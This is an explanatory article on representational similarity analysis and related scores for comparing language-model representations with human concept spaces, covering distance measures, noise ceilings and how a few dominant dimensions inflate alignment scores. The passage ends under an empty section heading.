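# When geometric alignment between model representations and human concept spaces misleads

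## How a model's similarity structure is compared with that of people

Geometric alignment is agreement between two systems about which items are close together and which are far apart. In research on artificial neural networks, the two systems are often a model and a group of people. For example, a language model turns each of the words "dog", "wolf" and "hammer" into a long list of numbers. Researchers measure the distances between these lists and compare them with people's judgements of how alike dogs, wolves and hammers are. Whether agreement shows that the model and the people share concepts depends on the items, distance measure and statistical test that the researchers chose, and on what it takes to share a concept.

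A system's representation of an item is a list of numbers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns a vector of n numbers to each input. In a language model, the numbers are the activations of the units at one layer, or stage of processing, so a word has a different representation at every layer. In a brain scan, they are signal strengths in voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the tissue. A volunteer who answers questions about words does not supply a vector, so psychologists have to infer a human concept space from the answers, an arrangement in which similar concepts are near each other.

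### Where the human distances come from

Human similarity judgments can be collected directly by showing people two items at a time and asking how similar they are. But the number of pairs grows quickly, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is 190 pairs for 20 items and 1,717,731 for 1,854. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, say that early studies covered so few human concepts because this method scales poorly.

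Odd-one-out choices avoid this problem. A participant sees three items and picks the one that least belongs, which amounts to judging the other two the most alike. One widely used dataset contains 4.7 million such choices, made by 12,340 online participants, about the 1,854 objects in THINGS, a database of object concepts and pictures. These choices cover under half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, so an algorithm estimates the rest. It gives every object a vector with no negative entries and few non-zero ones, then adjusts the vectors until objects that people treat as alike are close together. The human similarity structure used in the comparison therefore comes partly from a fitted model.

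Researchers can also give models the same task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and fitted a 66-dimensional space to each set. Some dimensions in the models' spaces were easy to interpret, such as one for "animal-related".

A third source is rating norms, tables of average ratings that many people have given to words. A common scale is valence, how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. If "funeral" averages 1.5 and "holiday" 8, their distance on that scale is 6.5. With several scales, each word gets a short vector, one number per scale. Researchers can also use the same table to compute distances between scales. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) does this with ratings of 766 words on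 10 semantic dimensions. The resulting 10 × 10 tables for people and five language models show which dimensions vary together across the words, but contain no distances between words.

The data from the model also come in two kinds, activations and answers to questions. Most of the methods below can take activations straight from inside the network. Studdiford and colleagues instead asked 77 open-weight models about 35,000 questions each of the form "which is more similar to x, y or z?", covering 128 of the THINGS concepts, and fitted a 30-dimensional space to the answers. They did this because there is no general method for finding which part of a model carries human-like semantic knowledge, and because a fair comparison should give people and models the same test. Their results therefore measure agreement in answers, whereas a match between human judgements and activations concerns the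 inside of the network.

### Comparing relations instead of vectors

Suppose a layer has 4,096 units and the human concept space has 66 dimensions. There is no way to tell which unit should correspond to which dimension, and probably no unit corresponds to any of them. The same problem arises when comparing two copies of a network trained from different random weights, since unit 17 in one need not have the same function as unit 17 in the other.

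In a 1970 paper on how people judge the shapes of US states, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that the internal representation of a square should be more closely related to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. The representation does not have to be square itself. They called this correspondence between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations a second-order isomorphism. A first-order isomorphism would be a resemblance between an object and its own representation.

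Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell applied the idea to neural networks in 2000. They compared networks with different input encodings and different numbers of hidden units, whose activations could not be compared directly. The networks nevertheless divided their activation spaces in similar ways, and Laakso and Cottrell concluded that the networks had learned similar internal representations. The supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* describes this history, including philosophers' disagreement over whether similar geometry could ever amount to similar meaning.

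Neuroscientists had an even harder matching problem, because they wanted to compare models with cell recordings and cell recordings with brain scans. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing tables of the dissimilarities between activity patterns, rather than the patterns themselves. This method is known as RSA. In a follow-up, *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, Kriegeskorte (2009) explains that each brain is as individual as a fingerprint at the scale of single neurons, but corresponding regions should do the same job, as fingers do. His main example compares 316 voxels from human inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to visual objects, with 674 single cells from the same region in two monkeys. The two tables of dissimilarities were correlated even though no voxel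 corresponds to any cell.

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* compares people's similarity judgements with recordings of the brain's magnetic field and reports a correlation as early as 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

### RSA step by step

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts from a set of items that both systems can process. The researcher obtains a vector for each item in one system, computes the distance between every pair of vectors, and enters the distances in a square table called the dissimilarity matrix. The researcher then builds a matrix for the other system, with the items in the same order. The correlation between the two matrices is the RSA score.

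The comparison can be done by hand for four items (dog, wolf, hammer and saw) and a toy model with two units. The model's vectors are (0, 0) for dog, (0, 3) for wolf, (4, 0) for hammer and (4, 3) for saw, and the distances between them are Euclidean. In this hypothetical example, people rate the dissimilarity of each pair from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Model distance | Human dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
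| dog–wolf | 3 | 2 |
| dog–hammer | 4 | 7 |
| dog–saw | 5 | 8 |
| wolf–hammer | 5 | 9 |
| wolf–saw | 4 | 7 |
| hammer–saw | 3 | 3 |

Laid out in full, each column would be a 4 × 4 matrix with zeros down the diagonal and every distance in it twice, once above the diagonal and once below. The researcher keeps only the upper triangle, which leaves the six numbers in the table. The model's distances average 4 and the human ones average 6. Subtracting the averages, multiplying the deviations pair by pair and adding up gives 4 + 0 + 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 12. The squared deviations sum to 4 for the model and 40 for people, so

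$$r = \frac{12}{\sqrt{4 \times 40}} \approx 0.95.$$

Published studies differ in how they measure distance and how they compare the matrices. A common distance is 1 minus the correlation between two vectors, which is 0 for identical patterns of ups and downs, 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for opposite ones. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing matrices with a rank correlation, reasoning that a model rarely predicts more than the order of the dissimilarities. Spearman's rank correlation for the toy example is 0.97.

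The usual significance test for a correlation can't show whether 0.95 is surprisingly high, because the six distances are not independent. Moving one item changes three of them. RSA uses a permutation test instead. The researcher leaves one matrix alone, shuffles the item labels of the other so that its rows and columns move together, and recomputes the correlation. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a correlation at least as high as the true labelling. This procedure, which ecologists call the Mantel test, is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, and in some kinds of data they are not.

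Four items have only 24 orderings, so all of them can be tried. Because the toy model's points form a rectangle, four of the orderings leave the distances unchanged, and none gives a higher correlation. The p-value is 4/24, about 0.17, so a correlation of 0.95 is not significant. Nili and colleagues set the minimum for the test at seven items, since six allow only 720 orderings, and their software calls for 20 items.

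If each of a dozen or more participants has a separate matrix, their software by default tests whether the correlation is reliably above zero across people. This test supports conclusions about new people, but Schütt and colleagues point out in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that it doesn't support conclusions about new items unless the analysis also treats the items as a sample from a larger population.

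### Two related scores

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of neural networks, measures the agreement between two tables of inner products after centring them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

K and L each hold the inner products between every pair of items within one of the two systems, H is the matrix that subtracts the means, and tr adds up the diagonal. The score runs from 0 to 1.

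Neighbour overlap is the share of each item's k nearest neighbours that the two systems have in common, averaged over all n items:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

where the two sets contain the k nearest neighbours of item i in system A and in system B. Huh and colleagues used it to compare vision models with language models, with k set to 10. In the toy example the overlap is a perfect 1 at k = 1 and again at k = 2, although the distances correlate at 0.95 and not at 1. The score depends on who the neighbours are and, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes, leaves the distances themselves unconstrained. At k = 3 it would be 1 for any model at all, because each item has only three others to be near. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) makes the same observation in general: the overlap goes to 1 as k approaches the size of the whole collection.

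### What leaves the score unchanged

Rotating the toy model's rectangle by any angle or swapping the two units changes none of the distances, so the RSA score stays the same. Multiplying every number by ten makes all the distances ten times longer but leaves the correlation at 0.95. However, tripling only the second unit's values increases the distance between dog and wolf to 9 while leaving dog and hammer 4 apart, and the correlation with the human ratings falls from 0.95 to −0.14.

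Rotating the vectors does not change the Euclidean distances or angles between them. Some rotations do change the correlation distance, because it first subtracts each vector's own mean across units, but relabelling the units does not.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a good similarity score should ignore rotation. Relabelling a network's hidden units, along with their connections, gives the same network, so the score should not change. Relabelling is a special case of rotation and reflection. In simple linear networks, rotating the input also makes no difference to how training proceeds. Ignoring rotation appealed to neuroscientists for much the same reason, since it let them set aside details specific to one brain and keep the structure that brains share.

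Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons why a similarity score should not ignore stretching as well. First, they prove that a score unchanged by every invertible linear transformation, stretches included, gives the same value for all layers with at least as many units as there are test items, provided the items' vectors are linearly independent. This applies to a language model with thousands of units tested on a few hundred words. Second, networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components, the directions along which their vectors vary most, so the relative size of directions seems to carry information. RSA and CKA keep that information, but as a result the large directions count for more in the score.

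### Noise ceilings

People disagree with each other and measurements are noisy, so even a perfect model of human similarity would have a correlation below 1 with the data. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the correlation that a perfect model would reach. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. For the upper bound, they correlate each participant's matrix with the average of all the participants' matrices. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that participant's own data. For the lower bound, they leave that participant out of the average, which underestimates the ceiling because the average then rests on fewer people.

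A model that scores 0.5 under a ceiling of 0.55 accounts for nearly everything the data could reveal, so the experimenter needs better data. If the ceiling is 0.9, the same score means the model is missing something that people have in common. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) uses agreement between people as a similar benchmark. In its second study, the RSA correlations between models and people improved to between 0.55 and 0.75 for sarcasm and Gen Z slang, but agreement between people was consistently higher.

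### From matching distances to shared concepts

A high correlation is direct evidence only that the distances between items in the model match those in people. Concluding that the model and people share concepts takes three separate inferences. The first is that both encode the same features of the items, such as whether a thing is alive. The second is that both carry out the same computation with those features, and the third is that they therefore share the concepts.

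Researchers differ in how much they infer from a match between similarity structures. Kriegeskorte holds that comparing dissimilarity matrices amounts, "in an intuitive sense", to comparing the information two systems represent. He adds that if a brain region's matrix closely matches people's judgements, the region might help to produce them. Nili and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that if a model explains some of the variance in a brain region, the region contains the information in the model, but they call this "a very low bar" for a computational account. Huh and colleagues go further and take growing alignment among networks as evidence that all of them are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Studdiford and colleagues hope that measuring alignment will lead to more faithful computational models of the human mind.

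Even inferring features from distances is uncertain. In the toy model, the first unit has the value 0 for dog and wolf and 4 for hammer and saw. It could equally be responding to living things, fur, metal, or how often a word appears in hardware catalogues. With these four items, all of those units would produce the same six distances and the same score of 0.95.

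## How the choice of distance measure changes the result

The toy example's score of 0.95 depends on using Euclidean distance between the vectors and Pearson's correlation between the tables. With cosine distance, which is at least as common, the score would be undefined, because cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and dog, at (0, 0), has no direction.

*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses cosine distance for captions, image features and brain responses. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) uses correlation distance for a similar comparison of 180 concepts. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses cosine distance for word vectors and Euclidean distance for word norms. All three compare the resulting tables of distances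 using Spearman's correlation.

### Four distances and what they ignore

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$d_E(x,y)=\lVert x-y\rVert,\qquad d_C(x,y)=1-\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Correlation distance is cosine distance computed after subtracting each vector's average from its entries. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) have a correlation distance of 0 because both rise in equal steps, although their Euclidean distance is more than 17.

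Mahalanobis distance takes account of noise. It uses a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the noise in each unit varies and how far the noise in one unit goes along with the noise in another:

$$d_M(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-y)}$$

A difference in a direction where the measurements are noisy counts for less than an equal difference where they are precise.

| Distance | What leaves it unchanged |
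|---|---|
| Euclidean | Adding the same vector to every item |
| Cosine | Making any item's vector longer or shorter |
| Correlation | Making any item's vector longer or shorter, or adding one number to all its units |
| Mahalanobis | Adding the same vector to every item, or stretching and mixing the units, if Σ changes with them |

These differences can change which items count as neighbours. For example, A = (1, 1) and B = (4, 4) point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, while the cosine of A and C = (1, 0) is 0.71. B is therefore A's nearest neighbour by cosine. But the Euclidean distance from A to B is 4.24 and from A to C only 1, so C is nearest by that measure.

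Mahalanobis distance can make either B or C the nearest neighbour of A, depending on the noise. If the two units have independent noise of equal size, it gives the same nearest neighbour as Euclidean distance. But if the noise in each unit has a variance of 1 and the two noises have a correlation of 0.95, most of the noise lies along the diagonal, which is also the direction from A to B. The distance is then 3.04 from A to B and 3.20 from A to C, so B is the nearest neighbour again.

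Cosine and Euclidean distance can order pairs of items differently only when the items' vectors differ in length. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measures put all pairs in the same order. How much the choice matters therefore depends on the items. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation in which the two measures closely agreed for a set of birds and bicycles but not for a set of dogs and aeroplanes.

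### Subtracting the mean

Before computing distances, researchers often centre their data by subtracting each unit's average across all the items. (Correlation distance instead subtracts each item's average across all the units.) Centring moves every point by the same amount, so Euclidean distances stay the same, but angles change because they depend on where the origin is.

The mean of A, B and C is (2, 1.67). Subtracting it from each point lowers the cosine similarity of A and B from 1 to −0.96 and raises that of A and C from 0.71 to 0.90. C is now A's nearest neighbour by cosine as well.

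The mean depends on which items are in the test. Adding a fourth item, D = (−6, −5), moves the mean to (0, 0), so centring changes nothing and A's nearest neighbour by cosine is B again. A researcher who centres the data and then uses cosine distance can therefore reverse the relation between two concepts by adding an unrelated third.

*The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (2013) is an early discussion of this problem in brain imaging. Ramírez, Revsine and Merriam (2020), in *What do across-subject analyses really tell us about neural coding?*, simulated two-layer networks with random connections and varied how strongly different images drove them. When they pooled simulated subjects, differences in overall response strength explained the pattern of similarities. Subtracting the mean also affected the results, and could produce what they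 call "deceptively complex" structure. They argue that differences in response strength could account for a published finding that face-responsive brain areas treat mirror-image views of a face alike.

Euclidean distance mixes differences in response strength with differences in pattern. Angle-based measures such as correlation distance avoid this, but they are unreliable when responses are weak. If two items produce hardly any response in a brain region, their measured patterns are mostly noise and point in random directions. Their correlation distance will be near 1, as if they were unrelated, although the region barely distinguishes them.

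### Which measure suits brain data

In *Measures of Neural Similarity*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Ahlheim and colleagues (2019) asked which measure best describes similarity in the brain. They reasoned that if two brain states are similar, a classifier should tend to confuse them. So they trained classifiers to tell pairs of stimuli apart from brain scans, computed the similarity of the same pairs with each candidate measure, and correlated the two sets of results. They used two datasets, one from 20 people who sorted 16 geometric shapes into categories and one from 14 people who judged the sizes of objects in 54 natural images.

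Within each study, largely the same measures did well across the 12 brain regions, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.96, but the correlation between the studies was −0.27. The z-scores below compare three of the measures with Pearson correlation, the usual choice. A positive value means the measure matched the classifier better than Pearson correlation did.

| Measure | Geometric shapes | Natural images |
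|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 12.1 | −5.2 |
| Cosine | 4.5 | −22.8 |
| Mahalanobis | −3.2 | 10.3 |

The studies differed in both task and stimuli, so the reversal could come from either. They also judged the measures against a classifier's errors, which may not match what people find similar. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran one check that did not depend on classifying the same pairs. They used 8,640 triplets from the image study to test whether a measure placed an object closer to one of the same shape than to one of a different shape. Measures that did well on this test tended to do well in the main analysis of the image study (a correlation of 0.63) and badly in the shape study (−0.81), so a measure's success in one experiment is a poor guide to its success in another.

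Walther and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis*, judged measures by whether they give the same result twice. In simulations and four sets of brain scans, Euclidean, Mahalanobis and correlation distances were substantially more reliable than classifier accuracy. Correcting for noise across voxels made every measure more reliable.

They preferred a cross-validated form of Mahalanobis distance, which removes a bias that noise causes. Suppose two items have identical true patterns across 100 voxels, and each measurement adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The squared Euclidean distance between the measured patterns will average 200, although the true distance is 0. To avoid this, the researcher measures both items twice, takes the difference between them in each run, and multiplies the first difference by the second:

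$$d^2_{cv}(x,y)=(x_1-y_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_2-y_2)$$

The noise in one run is unrelated to the noise in the other, so its contribution averages out to zero. Individual estimates can be negative, but an average of zero now means the patterns do not differ. If every item is equally noisy, the bias in ordinary squared distances raises them all by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. If some items are noisier than others, the bias also changes the order.

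This method is hard to apply to a language model because the model's activations for a fixed text do not vary from run to run as brain scans do, so there is no measurement noise from which to estimate Σ. A researcher could use the spread of the items instead, but then stretching the space would barely affect the distances. Kornblith and colleagues showed that a score unaffected by any such stretching cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many dimensions as there are items. Reliability is also not enough, since a distance can be perfectly repeatable and still leave out what people care about.

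### Units with very large values

In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel reported that a few units in the language models of the time had high variance and averages far from zero, and that these units "completely dominate cosine similarity".

A single unit with very large values can change which words count as close. For example, a layer might have 1,000 ordinary units, each either +1 or −1, and one unit that reaches 100. "Doctor" and "gravel" agree on 500 of the ordinary units, as expected by chance, but both have the value 100 on the large unit, so their cosine is 0.91. "Doctor" and "nurse" agree on 750 ordinary units, but "nurse" has the value 30 on the large unit, so their cosine is only 0.77. The large unit therefore makes "gravel" closer to "doctor" than "nurse" is. Euclidean distance has the same problem, with "gravel" 45 away from "doctor" and "nurse" 77 away.

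If the large unit had the same value for every word, it would push all the cosines towards 1 but barely change their order, so a rank correlation between the tables would stay almost the same. The order changes because its value also varies from word to word.

The simplest remedy is to standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the large unit counts about as much as any other. A second remedy is to subtract the mean and remove the largest principal components. The suggested number is one for every hundred units, or about 41 in a layer of 4,096. The third is to compare two vectors by Spearman's correlation, which replaces the values in each vector with their ranks. The large unit then just has the highest rank, and this method needs no corpus to estimate means and standard deviations.

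These remedies have drawbacks. Standardising includes centring, so the result depends on the items used to compute the means. It also gives a unit that hardly varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, although Kornblith and colleagues argued that relative size carries information. Removing the largest components may remove directions that separate broad categories.

The effect of standardising varies between sets of sentences, even within one model. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) computed cosine similarities for noun compounds in sentences before and after standardising, and compared the two rankings. For LLaMA2, an open-weight language model, the rank correlation was 0.96 on one set of English sentences and 0.65 on another. Someone who checked only the first set might have concluded that standardising barely changes the ranking.

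### Measures in comparisons of models with people

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two measures of similarity between activation vectors, cosine and Spearman's correlation across units, against human ratings. They gave LLaMA3-70B, an open-weight model, definitions of concepts and took its activations just before it produced the matching word. One set of human ratings, SimLex-999, measures similarity in the strict sense. The other, MTurk-771, mainly measures relatedness. "Coffee" and "cup", for example, are related but not similar.

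| Human ratings | Cosine | Spearman across units |
|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.705 | 0.771 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.668 | 0.755 |

Both columns use the same activations, yet a reader who saw only one column could form a different view of how closely the model matches people. For older word vectors, the two measures gave nearly equal results. Outlying units would explain a difference in the newer model, and Xu and colleagues mention cosine's sensitivity to outliers as a reason to try another measure. But the result for BERT, an early language model of the same general design, also changed little, from 0.581 to 0.575 on SimLex-999, so the problem does not affect all such models equally.

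They chose Spearman's correlation as their main measure because it matched the human ratings better, and they used whichever measure worked best for each older set of word vectors. This treats the models evenly, but because the ratings helped select the measure, agreement with them is no longer an independent test. Their comparison with odd-one-out choices is less open to this objection because it uses other data.

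Some of their conclusions hardly depend on the measure. They compared the model's dissimilarity matrix after 24 example definitions with the one after 120. The correlation between the two was 0.970 with Spearman similarity and 0.962 with cosine.

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, examined when the choice of measure begins to change the conclusions. They compared 27 representations of speech, including trained models, untrained networks and simple sound features, in 15 languages. They judged each representation against the acoustic arrangement of vowels, which can be measured from the recordings without any of the models. RSA, CKA and Procrustes, which rotates one set of vectors to fit another, ranked the 27 representations in almost the same order, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.97. Much of that agreement came from the easy contrast between trained and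 untrained networks. Among the 16 trained models and sound features, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

Changing only the distance measure within RSA affected the ranking of languages more than the ranking of representations. The old and new rankings of the representations had a correlation of 0.93. For the languages, ranked by how well the representations captured their vowels, the correlation was only 0.43, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.81. The choice of vowels mattered even more than the choice of measure. The experiment included no human judgements, but a study of whether a model matches English speakers better than Polish speakers makes the same kind of comparison between languages.

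### Correlating the two tables

After computing both dissimilarity matrices, the researcher must choose how to correlate them. Pearson's correlation is highest when one set of distances is an increasing linear function of the other, so squaring the distances in one matrix changes the result. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the distances, so squaring them has no effect. Kendall's correlation also uses only order, but it compares the distances two at a time and counts how often the same one is larger in both matrices.

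Different distance measures can rank two models differently. The human ratings below come from the earlier toy example. The category model only distinguishes animals from tools, while the graded model has a different distance for every pair but puts some pairs in the wrong order.

| Pair | People | Category model | Graded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| dog–hammer | 7 | 1 | 6 |
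| dog–saw | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| wolf–hammer | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| wolf–saw | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| hammer–saw | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The category model scores higher than the graded model on Pearson's correlation (0.96 to 0.83) and Spearman's (0.84 to 0.78). The graded model scores higher on τ<sub>a</sub>, the simplest form of Kendall's correlation (0.67 to 0.53).

Ties cause the reversal. The six distances form 15 pairs. The category model orders 8 pairs correctly and ties the other 7, so its τ<sub>a</sub> is 8/15. The graded model orders 12 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and people rate the two distances in the last pair as equal, so its τ<sub>a</sub> is (12 − 2)/15. Spearman's correlation lowers the graded model's score for its errors but takes little off the category model's score for its ties. τ<sub>b</sub>, a version of Kendall's correlation that adjusts for ties, has the same effect and puts the category model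 ahead again, 0.76 to 0.69. τ<sub>a</sub> is safer when a comparison includes a model with only a few categories.

Rank correlations also become coarse when there are few items. Five vowels give ten pairwise distances, so Spearman's correlation can change only in steps of about 0.012. Khaous and Wisniewski found four models with exactly the same score when comparing five vowels.

### Choosing a measure in advance

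The best reason to have so many distance measures is that they suit different questions. Suppose A = (1, 1) is a model's vector for "annoyed" and B = (4, 4) is its vector for "furious". Cosine distance treats them as identical because they point in the same direction. This is reasonable if the hypothesis is only that the model distinguishes kinds of emotion as people do. If the hypothesis also covers how strong the emotion is, cosine distance can't test that part, because it ignores the vectors' lengths. Mahalanobis distance is the right measure for a researcher who wants to know how easily some later stage could tell two noisy patterns apart.

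Disagreement between measures can be informative. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares people with language models on two tasks, rating words and generating properties for them. On 93 words used in both tasks, the models matched people better when rating, whichever measure was used. But the difference between the tasks was 0.19 by Spearman's correlation, 0.27 by Pearson's and 0.39 by RSA. The two correlations compare the answers directly, while RSA compares the similarities between words that the answers imply. When generating, models could mention each type of property about as often as people do but attach it to different concepts, and this affected RSA most.

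Many hypotheses are too vague to determine which distance measure to use. For example, "the model organises concepts as people do" does not specify whether the length of a vector matters. Four distances, three treatments of the vectors (raw, centred or standardised) and three matrix correlations give up to 36 scores for one model and one set of people, though some will be identical. A researcher who computes them all and reports only the highest will overstate the match.

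Researchers can prevent this by fixing the measure before they see the scores, or by choosing it on one set of items and reporting the result on another. Neither step shows that the measure suits the hypothesis. To show that, they have to say which differences between vectors should count and why, and report whether the conclusion holds under the other reasonable measures.

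## How a few dominant dimensions can produce a high score

The squared Euclidean distance between two items is a sum with one term for each dimension. A dimension on which the items differ a lot can determine the order of the distances almost by itself, while one on which they barely differ adds a small amount to every pair and hardly affects the order. If a model and people agree on that one dominant dimension, their dissimilarity matrices will correlate even if they agree on nothing else.

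### A worked example

Suppose systems A and B represent the same large set of items, half of them animals and half tools. On one dimension, the animals are a distance g from the tools in both systems. Each system also has k private dimensions. Every item's value on each private dimension is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and A's draws are independent of B's.

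The squared distance between items i and j in system A is

$$D^A_{ij}=g^2z_{ij}+\sum_{m=1}^{k}(a_{im}-a_{jm})^2$$

where z is 1 if one item is an animal and the other a tool, and 0 otherwise. System B has the same first term and its own private values in the second.

Half of all pairs are mixed, so z has a variance of 1/4 and the first term has a variance of g⁴/4. The difference between two private values is normal with variance 2s². Squaring a normal variable that has mean 0 and variance v gives a variable with variance 2v², so each private dimension contributes 8s⁴ and all of them together contribute 8ks⁴. The two systems have only the first term in common, which makes their covariance g⁴/4. Dividing by the variance of the squared distances, which is the same in both systems, gives the correlation:

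$$r=\frac{g^4/4}{g^4/4+8ks^4}$$

With g = 6, k = 19 and s = 1, this is 324/(324 + 152), or about 0.68. Many researchers would be pleased with that score, even though the systems share only one of their twenty dimensions. The shared dimension has a variance of (g/2)² = 9 and each private one has a variance of 1, so the shared dimension accounts for 9/28, or about a third, of each system's total variance.

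A third of the variance produces a correlation of 0.68 because a dimension's influence on the squared distances grows with the square of its variance. The 19 private dimensions stay the same throughout the table, and only the gap between animals and tools changes.

| Gap between the groups (g) | Shared dimension's part of the variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.03 |
| 4 | 17% | 0.30 |
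| 6 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 8 | 46% | 0.87 |

The correlation also rises when the private variance is spread more thinly. With the same total of 19 divided among 190 private dimensions, it reaches 0.96, even though the systems now share only one dimension in 191. The many small independent differences average out, so the private distance is nearly the same for every pair, and the gap between the groups accounts for almost all the variation in distance.

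The formula assumes many items, two equal groups and no differences within a group on the shared dimension. If only a tenth of the items are animals, fewer pairs are mixed and the correlation falls from 0.68 to 0.56. With equal groups, using ordinary distances instead of squared ones leaves the correlation at 0.68, and Spearman's correlation is about 0.69, so ranking the distances doesn't solve the problem.

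CKA is even higher in this example, at 0.81. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) show why in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They replaced one principal component of a dataset with noise and derived how far CKA and a related score, normalised Bures similarity, should fall. The drop in CKA is proportional to the square of that component's variance, while the drop in normalised Bures similarity is proportional to the variance itself. Normalised Bures similarity would be 0.32 here, equal to the fraction of the variance in the shared dimension.

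They also started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. The largest component of the recordings appeared in the adjusted noise first. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when CKA was near its maximum of 1, a classifier identified which of the two was relevant less accurately from the adjusted noise than from the real recordings.

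### Why simple features take up so much variance

A feature's variance would be a reasonable guide to its importance if the features a network used more also had more variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training small networks to compute two features of a string of binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The features were statistically independent, each had its own output, and the trained networks computed both without error on new data.

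In the follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, while the hard one explained only around 5%. By the arithmetic above, ten times the variance means about a hundred times the influence on squared distances. An RSA score for this network would therefore barely reflect the hard feature, which is half of what the network computes.

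The networks use the hard feature even though its variance is small. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the activations along the direction that encoded it, the network's output for the hard feature flipped while its output for the easy one stayed the same. Flipping the output for the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations than flipping the output for the easy one.

One cause of the imbalance is the order of learning. The networks normally learned the easy feature almost at once, and its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while they improved on the hard one. Training a network on the hard feature first and adding the easy one later narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated.

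The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature through different intermediate steps, which leave different patterns in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance explained by every possible combination of the four relevant inputs. A large gap remained when both features were trained together, but it closed under this measure when the hard feature was trained first. In some of those cases, the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

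Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks learned both perfectly.

These were small networks trained on artificial tasks, and the simplest feature did not always account for the most variance in their representations. In ResNets, a type of image network, an object's shape accounted for more of the variance than its colour when each picture showed a single object, even though colour was easier and was learned first. Some combinations of training settings also slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training. So a researcher can expect some features to dominate a model's distances, but can't assume they are the simplest or the most important to its computation.

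In the 2025 follow-up, a network trained on both features had very high RSA similarity to networks trained only on the easy one and very low similarity to networks trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained only on the hard feature were not very similar to each other, so a low score can be as misleading as a high one.

### Broad categories in human judgements

Human similarity judgements also depend heavily on a few broad distinctions, at least when the items are as varied as the 1,854 objects in THINGS. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained image networks on very few categories to see how well they would match people. They represented about 1.26 million photographs with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, then split the photographs at the median of each of the first three principal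 components to make eight categories. They then trained a network from scratch to predict only the category.

This network matched the human similarity space better than the same network trained on the usual 1,000 categories. It also scored higher than every ready-made model tested, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, a large model trained without labels. Training on eight hand-defined classes, which combined natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also beat training on the 1,000 categories. Neither form of training required a network to tell a beagle from a spaniel, so a leading score on this test is poor evidence that a model draws the finer distinctions that people make.

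Mehta and Bonner also looked at single concepts, and the eight-class network was better for 82% of them. But they scored each concept by its distances to all the others, most of which belong to other categories. A network can do well on "dog" by placing it near the animals and far from the tools, regardless of how it arranges dogs, wolves and foxes.

### Checking what is left without the dominant dimension

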